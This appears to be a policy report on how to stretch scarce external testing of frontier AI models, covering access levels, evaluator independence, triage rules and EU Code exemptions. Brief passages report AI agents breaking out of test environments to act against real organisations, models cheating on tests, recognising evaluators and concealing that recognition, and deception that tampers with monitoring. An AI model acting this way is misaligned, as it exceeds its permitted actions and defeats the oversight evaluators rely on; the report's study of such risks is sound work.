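# Strategies for stretching scarce external AI testing capacity

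## What external testing of AI models involves and why there is too little of it

External testing, also called third-party evaluation, is the examination of an AI model by people who do not work for the company that developed it. It mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models that can write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer, and whose performance is at or near the best of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general tests. An unchanged model can therefore drop out of the category within a year, and the models that replace it are the least understood because they are new.

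Developers run most safety tests themselves. The usual reason for bringing in outsiders is that the staff who judge whether a model is safe to release work for a company that earns money by releasing it. Outsiders may also know things a developer does not, for example about pathogens or classified weapons work. There is some evidence that outside testing helps. Brundage and colleagues point to pre-release tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

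An evaluator is any organisation or person that does this work. An audit checks a company's claims or practices against a standard, and may or may not include testing the company's models. News stories and bills often confuse audits with testing. An auditor could spend a month examining who signs off releases and how well the company guards its model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which in effect are the model) without testing the model itself.

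### What evaluators look for

Evaluators mostly test whether a model can give real help towards a biological or chemical weapon, break into computer systems, or manipulate people on a large scale, and whether its developer could lose control of it.

Evaluators can't test weapons risks with real weapons, so they use substitute tests and constantly worry about whether these measure the danger. A test of pathogen knowledge may show only that a model has learned microbiology. A "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a prepared system and find a hidden string of text, may measure puzzle-solving more than skill at attack. Both examples come from *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), in which the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, describes how its members use outside assessors.

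The best-known evaluator of loss-of-control risks is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit. It began by measuring what AI agents (models that act on a computer over many steps) can do unaided, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. It now also studies whether agents might do things no human intended, and whether anyone would detect and contain them.

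Manipulation is the least settled of these subjects. Brundage and colleagues classify large-scale disinformation as misuse, but put emotional dependence on AI in a separate category for harms that arise from people's interactions with it. By their comparison, company policies and the EU's code cover the second category only in part, and California's and New York's frontier AI laws omit it.

In all these areas, an evaluator can test what a model can do or what it tends to do. A model that could write an effective attack but always refuses is safe as long as it keeps refusing. Most tests still measure ability, though Brundage and colleagues see tests of tendencies, such as deception, becoming more common.

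### The steps of one engagement

An engagement starts with a contract that sets what the evaluator may examine and for how long, who pays, and what the evaluator may publish. Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as bespoke and confidential, and say developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The contract also sets the type of work. In the Forum's scheme, a developer may want confirmation, where outsiders check or rerun its own tests, a robustness check, where they use their own methods, or extra staff and specialist knowledge during a busy period. Rerunning a few results that landed close to a danger threshold takes much less work than an open-ended attempt to break a model's safeguards.

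The developer then gives the evaluator access to the model. Most evaluators get only black-box access, which means they send prompts through an API, the programming connection that ordinary customers use, and read the responses. Deeper access can include the model's chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before answering), internal documents or the weights. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave much deeper access than most evaluators get. It announced on October 15, 2026 that it had brought six METR employees into its offices with company equipment and internal tools, while keeping the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Documents alone may not help an evaluator much. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30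 AI companies, told Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors need access to people.

Once access is agreed, the evaluator builds tests or adapts existing ones. Some are questions with an answer key, but a test for agents is more often a working environment, such as a simulated company network to attack, with scoring rules. Building tests takes specialists. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports, for instance, that the data company Scale built a chemistry-risk test called DualChem in partnership with the US centre. It can also be expensive. In Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that someone had asked his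 firm for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, one in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. To do that responsibly, he would have to buy knowledge of such flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments are rival bidders. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not counting the cost of running the models.

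Testers now also have to keep the model contained within the test environment. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AISI has disclosed that agents in one of its own routine cyber evaluations took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

How long a finished test stays useful is in dispute. IFP, a Washington think tank that estimated the cost of the US centre's duties in May 2026, expects tests to last many years before they need major updates. That already looks optimistic in cybersecurity, where by July many frontier models scored so high on the routine tests that the scores were of little use in measuring the limits of their abilities.

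A model often performs below its full ability when evaluators test it without first adjusting the setup. Elicitation means drawing out that ability by trying different instructions, adding tools, and changing the scaffolding, which is the software that lets the model take steps, keep notes and try again. There is no standard procedure, so evaluators have to experiment to find the setup that works best. Rushing does the most harm at this step because too little elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

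Evaluators then have to analyse the results, because raw scores can mislead. IFP describes them reading hundreds of pages of chain of thought to see whether a model brute-forced its solution, or failed only because the question was faulty. Newer models make this harder. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models cheat more and increasingly recognise tests, so it is hard to know how they would behave in ordinary use. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, tested a related problem by keeping the tasks the same and varying only who the model appeared to be talking to. When that person was an AI lab employee, models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically. The effects were small on average, Krywko reports. But older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, and newer ones no longer do, which leaves evaluators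 with less evidence in the transcript.

External testing ends with a report, which Brundage and colleagues say should state the scope (including what the evaluator left out, and why), the level of confidence, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommendations. They want the full text to go to the company's board and a summary to the public. Practice falls well short of that. System cards, the documents developers publish alongside a model, often omit the outside testers' methods and sometimes their names. The results also cover only the version tested, and companies frequently update their systems without having outsiders test them again.

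### Who does the testing

External testing is done by non-profits such as METR and Transluce, specialist firms such as EquiStamp and Scale, and government institutes. METR is funded mainly by donations, along with a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free access to their models. The main government institutes are AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, which is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

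The organisations that do this testing are all small. METR had 35 people in August 2026, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Chinese finance site 金融界 (2026) in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*. A year earlier, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a count posted on a web forum, put METR at 31, Apollo Research (a specialist evaluator) at 19 and the UK institute at 50.

The British figure of 50 staff looks too low. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts the US centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, which would put the British budget near $80 million. IFP estimates that one technical employee of the US centre costs about $350,000 a year, all costs included. At that rate, $80 million would pay for more than 200 people. Some of the money must go on computing and other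 costs, so the true headcount is unclear, but 50 is probably out of date or covers only part of the staff.

The US centre's $10 million budget could pay for fewer than 30 such employees, with nothing left for computing. IFP put the centre's fiscal 2026 funds nearer $15 million, enough for a little over 40, because it included part of a loan from a federal technology fund.

Together, the four employ roughly 130 to 300 people, depending mostly on the British headcount. Including smaller organizations, a fair estimate for 2026 is a few hundred full-time staff worldwide, not all of whom test models. By comparison, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI labs signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI might be advancing faster than people can control it.

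The reasons for the shortage differ from place to place. At CAISI the reason is largely money. IFP estimates that the centre needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of its duties and $84 million to do all of them. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 was $27 million. Sexton (2026) calls for at least $100 million in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. As of November 2026 the centre also had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

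METR's founder, Beth Barnes, says her organisation can raise funds but cannot find the people it needs, even with salaries of up to $503,000. IFP's budget for the US centre assumes $195,200. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, Irwin (2026) finds the same shortage across the field and warns that training people may take longer than many realise. Part of the difficulty is the range of expertise required. Chiodo argues that an audit team must include every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it lacks.

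### Shorter windows, more models

Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single rate-limited connection with other testers, so they soon hit its caps and could not run large or thorough evaluations before release. Chan attributes this to access being voluntary. Developers can withdraw it, he said, and "you have to stay on their good side". Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, has heard much the same from evaluators who want companies to let them back in. Most of the complaints are anonymous and come from people who would like more testing time, so it is hard to tell how widespread the problem is.

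Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, noted in November 2026, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, that Google DeepMind had released four models in seven weeks. An evaluator who wanted three weeks with each would have needed twelve weeks for that developer alone. The full workload may be larger. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important moment, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal testing. If he is right, evaluators should examine models earlier, including ones the public never sees.

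Meanwhile, demand for outside scrutiny is rising, mostly through law and politics. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers of models that could pose systemic risks are to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), though the Code exempts models similar enough to one already assessed. In September 2026, California passed two laws, one setting standards for independent verification organisations and the other creating a registry of evaluators. A proposal in Massachusetts would give independent verification organisations advance access to models. Also in September, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors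 under the accord. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

People have proposed eight main ways of stretching the supply of external testing. Evaluators could use triage rules to choose which models to test, or review a developer continuously instead of examining every release. They could share test suites and automate part of the work with software and AI models. A common fund could pay the testers, who could also form consortia or work through industry bodies. Government institutes could test models jointly. An oversight body could accredit commercial auditors, which would bring new people into the work.

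## Coverage, depth and independence

Coverage, depth and independence are better measures for comparing strategies for stretching external testing than the number of tests, because a hundred tests of one model leave every other model unexamined. Coverage is the share of models, versions and risks that get any external test. Depth is how thorough a test is, which depends on its length, the evaluator's access to the model, and the effort put into elicitation. Independence is the evaluator's freedom from the developer in funding, access, methods and publication.

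### Coverage

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards, about seven per card, to the organisations behind them. Of these, 68% were the developers' own. That leaves a little over two outside evaluations per card, and the same organisations appear in the cards of several developers. Outside evaluations also cover fewer risks when two evaluators test the same thing, such as a model's hacking skills.

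Differences between versions of a model are easy to overlook. In February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a spokesperson first said the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. Anyone who had listed "Gemini 3" as tested would have counted the much stronger version too. Safeguards can also change late. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the public had to take OpenAI's word for them.

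Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for auditing a company's most visible product and treating it as typical of the rest. A developer also has internal research models, partner previews and versions adapted for individual customers, and any of these may be riskier.

Coverage figures also depend on which models are counted. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only nine models had results published by launch. The count includes companies' own tests, so the share with published external results can't be higher. But many of the 857 were probably small models that no evaluator would spend a week on, and companies may have tested others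 privately.

### Depth

A test with ten thousand questions can still be shallow. If the evaluator sends them all through a chat interface, the score measures how well the model answers questions but gives little evidence of what it could do with tools and a day to work. Adding questions makes the score more precise, but it can't reveal abilities that the setup gives the model no chance to use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models as chatbots.

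*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades depth by what the developer provides. At Access Level 1, the evaluator has only black-box access, but the developer also supplies the chain of thought, a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse, and a way to switch off the filters that block dangerous prompts and answers. The developer also gives the evaluator basic information about the model and at least 20 business days.

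Access Level 2, or "grey-box", adds log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each possible next piece of text and let evaluators get a reliable estimate from fewer runs. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on chosen examples, which may bring out abilities that refusal training hides. At Access Level 3, or "white-box", evaluators can inspect and alter the model's internal calculations, read the developer's full internal test reports, and take longer than 20 business days.

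Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice: best practice, the state of the art, and "more innovative" methods. They think developers could offer Level 2 now. In practice, access has often fallen short of Level 1, at least in the time allowed. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. The case for Level 3 is less certain because the evidence comes from models whose weights are public. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

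Brundage and colleagues instead use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence a finished audit deserves. The levels apply to a company as well as its models.

| Level | Length | What the auditor works with | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Mostly black-box access to one system, plus some internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
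| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems, decision records, staff interviews | Problems outside the areas sampled; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, with authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

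They recommend AAL-1, which matched the best existing practice when they wrote in January 2026, as a floor for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They describe their cost estimates as loose guesses, and several of the co-authors work for organisations that would do the audits.

The two scales don't match exactly. AAL-1 includes some data that Charnock and colleagues would call grey-box. More importantly, an evaluator with Access Level 3 could use it badly and still produce a shallow audit. AAL-4 has no counterpart among the Access Levels, because it depends on showing that the developer isn't hiding another model.

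### Independence

Most evaluators are legally separate from the companies they test, but this does not guarantee independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, and finds that some of the same people sit on several boards, one leader used to work for OpenAI, and many of the organisations grew on money from the same philanthropic movement. Shared philanthropic funding is a different problem from dependence on developers, because a charity that funds ten evaluators may push them all the same way without giving any AI company influence over them. Judging a company's influence requires knowing who pays, who grants access, who chooses the method and who controls publication.

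Money is the most familiar pressure on evaluators' independence. Brundage and colleagues point out that paying evaluators the same whatever they find doesn't remove this pressure, because the evaluators may still want the next contract. In other industries, auditing rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, and an AI auditor could easily exceed that share because there are so few frontier developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Free use of models, which METR accepts from developers, is a mild form of payment in kind. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to "auditee pays", in which the tested company chooses and pays its tester, and a common fund is one option.

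Developers can limit the access they grant to external evaluators. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and in November the company named staff from four organisations as "embedded assessors". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

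Whoever chooses an audit's method can determine its result without altering the evidence, and even an honest auditor can achieve little if the scope is wrong. New York City passed a law in 2021 that required audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage leads, tried to protect the evaluator's choices in a pilot with Google DeepMind. Google could not see the test prompts, and AVERI took no payment, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Hidden prompts also make it harder for a developer to train its model on the test.

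OpenAI supports outside assessors in publishing their work after a confidentiality and accuracy review. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded similar terms, with company review and possible redaction, in its notes on testing by AISI and Apollo. Some review is reasonable, since a report on pathogens could contain dangerous details, but readers can't tell whether a redaction hides dangerous information or something that would embarrass the company. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests a compromise in which a company could dispute findings before a panel that had no part in the evaluation, but unresolved disputes would stay visible in the record. Every evaluation would also produce a public statement of its boundaries, result and limitations. That would be a large improvement on the reports reviewed in *Audit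 Cards* (2025), most of which left out conflicts of interest and the evaluators' level of access.

### An invented capacity budget

This section uses an invented budget with round numbers to compare strategies on the same terms. The numbers do not describe the real field.

Suppose there are 100 evaluators, each working 45 weeks a year, who spend 40% of their time on hands-on testing and the rest on research, hiring, negotiating access and other work. That gives 100 × 45 × 0.4 = 1,800 person-weeks of testing a year. One deep test of one model for one risk takes 24 person-weeks: 10 to build the test, 10 to run it and read the transcripts, and 4 to write the report. So the evaluators can do 1,800 ÷ 24 = 75 deep tests a year.

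In this example, developers release 40 frontier models a year, and each needs testing for four risks: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. That makes 160 model-risk pairs, so 75 tests, each of a different pair, would cover 47% of them.

The cost is at least plausible. At $350,000 a year each, IFP's estimate for the US centre, the 100 evaluators would cost $35 million a year, or about $467,000 a test. That is within the price range of an AAL-1 engagement, though such an engagement would normally cover several risks, so the invented test examines its single risk in more depth. Time is a tighter constraint. Running the test and reading the transcripts would keep three people busy for most of a 20-day access window. If the developer allowed only one week, the same work would need ten people.

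The 75 tests cover 47% of model-risk pairs only if no two go to the same pair. Evaluators could reach that figure by testing 18 models for all four risks and a nineteenth for three, leaving 21 models untested, or by testing all 40 for one risk and 35 of them for a second. If every model had two major updates in the year and each update needed fresh tests, there would be 480 pairs and coverage would drop to 16%.

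### What one more test is worth

Testing does little good if nobody acts on the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, reviewed 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could point to a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate company response, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that was publicly documented and attributed to the finding. They found policy responses to 40 of the 211, only one of which involved binding action.

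The true response rate to serious findings is almost certainly above 14%, but outsiders can't tell by how much. A developer that fixed a problem quietly would count as not having responded, and some problems that evaluators catch before release may never appear in a public report.

The study found 25 documented responses to significant findings in 449 reports, or one for every 18 reports. If that rate held, the 75 tests in the invented budget would lead to about four responses. Doubling the number of evaluators would raise that to about eight. Persuading companies to respond to 28% of significant findings instead of 14% would have the same effect and might well be cheaper. The comparison is crude, since the reports include academic papers as well as institute evaluations, and an average is a poor guide to the value of the next test. Still, it supports the Belfer researchers' view that formal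 procedures for response and follow-up, like those for food, drugs and finance, would help.

### One deep test or ten shallow ones

The 24 person-weeks needed for one deep test could instead cover ten shallow tests of 2.4 person-weeks each, enough to run an existing set of tasks through an API and write up the scores. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten new models each have a 10% chance of having a certain dangerous ability. A deep test detects the ability in 80% of the models that have it, a shallow test detects it in 20%, and neither gives false alarms. On average, the ten shallow tests find 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2 dangerous models, and the deep test finds 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The shallow tests would find more as long as each caught more than 8% of cases.

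A model that passes the deep test has about a 2% chance of having the ability, while one that passes a shallow test has about an 8% chance, barely lower than before the test. If ten developers truthfully announced that outsiders had tested their models and found nothing, the public would learn almost nothing. For some dangers, the 20% catch rate overestimates what shallow tests would find. If an ability appears only after fine-tuning or weeks of elicitation, all ten shallow tests will miss it for the same reason.

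Deeper tests are also likely to be less independent. They usually need early access and a helpful-only version of the model, which only the developer can supply, so the developer gains a say over scope and publication. If the developer can block an unfavorable report, the public learns no more than if nobody had run the test. Evaluators need no permission to test a model that is already public. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a June 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as having had no company involvement. Models with public weights avoid this trade-off between depth and independence, because anyone can fine-tune them and examine their internals.

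When some models are more worrying than others, one deep test can find more dangerous models than ten shallow ones, but only if the evaluators know in advance which model to pick. If one of the ten models has a 50% chance of having the dangerous ability and the other nine have a 5% chance each, a deep test of the most worrying model finds 0.4 dangerous models on average, about twice the 0.19 found by ten shallow tests.

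## Rules for deciding which models get tested

Evaluators rarely know in advance which model most deserves a deep test, so they need a triage rule for deciding which models get the scarce testers. No triage rule adds capacity, so the evaluators in the hypothetical budget can still deeply test at most 75 of the year's 160 model-risk pairs.

A good rule is to run those tests where danger is more likely. Suppose half of the pairs have a 10% chance of having a hidden dangerous ability and the other half a 2% chance, and that a deep test again catches 80% of cases. Evaluators who spread the 75 tests evenly would find 3.6 dangerous abilities a year (75 × 0.06 × 0.8). If they used all 75 on the riskier half, they would find 6.

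Who applies the rule also matters, because a developer that decides whether its own model needs an outside test has a stake in the answer.

### Computing power and money

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. It probably appeals to legislators because developers can forecast it before a training run starts and a number is hard to dispute. *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) gives the EU AI Act's threshold as 10²⁵ operations. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) set a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The count includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer could not stay under the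 threshold by splitting the work into stages. California's frontier AI law also uses 10²⁶ operations.

Compute rules work poorly for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a much larger one. The small model can gain a good part of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. The July bill counts compute from later work on "a preceding foundation model", but the small model is arguably not a modified version of the larger one. If it isn't, a small model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the European threshold but not the American one, even if the larger model took 10²⁷.

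The bill also let the official in charge raise the threshold but not lower it. Raising it makes sense if cheaper hardware brings harmless models above it. But if training methods keep getting more efficient, the same dangerous ability takes less compute each year, and the official would need to lower the threshold.

Revenue and spending thresholds select developers rather than models. A House draft that preceded the July bill covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill replaced this with a joint test of revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the duties each tier would have, and each higher tier would also have the duties of those below it.

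| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | A public report on each new or substantially modified frontier model when it is deployed; reports to the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents, such as theft of a model's weights |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published risk framework and a yearly outside audit of compliance with it |
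| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

This scheme works poorly for a laboratory that has spent $20 billion and sells almost nothing. With revenue under $50 million, the laboratory would need neither the risk framework nor the yearly audit, and it would owe public reports only once it made a model available to others. Even if its revenue reached $4 billion, it would still escape the ongoing assessment. The drafters may have wanted to use both spending and revenue because spending is the better sign of what a laboratory can build and revenue is the better sign of whether it can afford an auditor.

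A developer would be the first to know whether it had crossed any of these thresholds. Officials could check revenue and spending against the developer's accounts, but would have more trouble checking compute without its training records.

### Performance and change

Brundage and colleagues' cutoff, which excludes models more than a year behind the state of the art on general tests, comes closer to what evaluators worry about. Outsiders can also apply it to any public model using published scores, without asking the developer. It could miss a specialised model, such as one that is excellent at designing proteins but poor at everything else. It also works badly for models with public weights, because copies stay in circulation after a model falls below the cutoff, and anyone can attach better tools to them.

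Other rules depend on how much has changed since the last model. Under the July bill, a developer would have to report on a "substantial modification", a significant change in a model's deployment that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples are releasing the weights, adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune the model. It left the detailed criteria to a later regulation.

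The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires developers to update a model's risk report when the model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting change materially. Further training, new tools or more computing power spent on each answer can all cause such a change. The requirement's wording would fit Google's much stronger update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, although the model kept its name.

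A rule that selects models for testing when they improve sharply on the previous release doesn't work for a new developer's first model, which has no earlier version to compare. It can also miss a series of small updates. Five updates that each improve a score by 4% raise it by 22% in total, though none is a large jump on its own. Comparing each update with the last version that outsiders tested, instead of with the last release, would fix this second problem.

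### Developers' thresholds and evaluators' choices

Developers also write their own rules. Under the Code, a developer defines tiers for each serious risk based on a model's abilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond anything the model has reached. The developer also chooses when it will run light tests during a model's life, for example after a set period, after a set amount of training or when access widens.

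This has an advantage, since the developer knows the model best and can test it long before release. But the developer also decides what goes into the rule. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing requires them to disclose these as choices. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

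Some risks, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, can go untested under the Code. It requires every developer to address four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale hacking and harmful manipulation. Emotional dependence falls under public mental health, which appears only among the examples that developers must consider when they list further risks. If a developer concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, it sets no risk tier for it, so no score will trigger a test.

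Evaluators could instead choose which models to test based on expected risk and how much they would learn from each test. Suppose model A has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability, model B has a 12% chance, and a deep test catches 80% of cases. Testing A would find 0.16 dangerous models on average, and testing B would find about 0.10. But if B is the first of three models trained by a new method, and the other two will almost certainly have the ability if B does, then testing B would expose about 0.29 dangerous models on average, making it the better choice.

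Such estimates are guesses, and evaluators can only choose among models that they know about and can access. The Code would help somewhat with access. After release, developers are to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and unless the case is exceptional, they may not delay publication for more than 30 business days. But developers write the criteria for accepting applicants, so they still have a say in who tests their models.

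### The EU Code's two exemptions

The Code's exemptions from external testing are the most detailed triage rules in force, though the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code was published on July 10, 2025, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list, and companies that have not signed must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

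A developer that has signed must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk before release, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. This comparison applies to each risk separately, so a model might be exempt from outside testing for biological weapons but still need it for hacking.

**The reference model.** The earlier model has to qualify as a "safe reference model" under Appendix 2.1, which sets three conditions:

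1. Either it reached the market before the Code's publication, or its developer has put it through the Code's full risk assessment, judged the risks acceptable and sent the report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.
2. The developer making the comparison can see enough of its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models. For anyone else's, the developer must hold everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights.
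3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The first condition allows a model from June 2025 that no outsider ever tested to serve as a reference. This matters less each month, because a new model that scores no higher than one from mid-2025 is now far behind the frontier. A larger gap is that a developer that looks for an evaluator and finds none can still complete the full assessment without an outside test, and its model can then serve as the reference that excuses the next one. Appendix 2.1 also does not expressly forbid using an excused model as a reference, though the AI Office could reply that such a model never went through the full process.

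**The comparison.** Under Appendix 2.2 the new model must also meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
2. Its scores on up-to-date "light-weight benchmarks" are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that add no material risk.
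3. No known difference between the models, for instance in design, tendencies, tools or safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

Suppose the reference model scored 60% on a hacking benchmark. A new model that scores 61% is probably within the margin, and one that scores 80% is not. At 65%, the developer has to argue that the increase is minor. The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to account for measurement errors and missing information, but the Code does not specify how wide.

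The third condition covers some risks that benchmarks miss. When a developer connects an unchanged model to a tool that can run programs on a customer's network, the model's scores on a question-and-answer test stay the same, but the risk of hacking may rise. If the developer can foresee that the risk could rise, it can't rely on the scores alone.

Besides the outside test, the status excuses the developer from offering evaluators free access after release and from publishing a summary of its risk report. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the updated report that its most capable models otherwise need every six months. The developer must justify the exemption to the AI Office, but the public might never learn that a model went without an outside test, or why.

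The AI Office is therefore the check on the developer. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it can probably re-examine only a few exemptions in depth.

A reference model can lose its status as safe, for example when a serious incident gives reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete everything it skipped for the newer one. Suppose a developer releases model B in January, skipping some requirements because of a comparison with model A, and criminals use A in a major attack in March. The six months end in September, and given how fast developers now release models, B may have been replaced by then. An incident with a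 similar model is also a reason to update B's risk report within "a reasonable amount of time", so the developer should have to act sooner, though the Code does not say how much sooner.

When no exemption applies, Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires that evaluators have adequate access, computing power, staff and information, and enough time to design or adapt a test, debug it, run it and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, but it is the nearest thing the field has to a norm.

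Four weeks is short if evaluators have to start from nothing. In the invented budget, building a test, running it and reading the transcripts takes 20 person-weeks per risk, so five people would need the full four weeks. Testing one model for all four risks would occupy 20 people, a fifth of the workforce.

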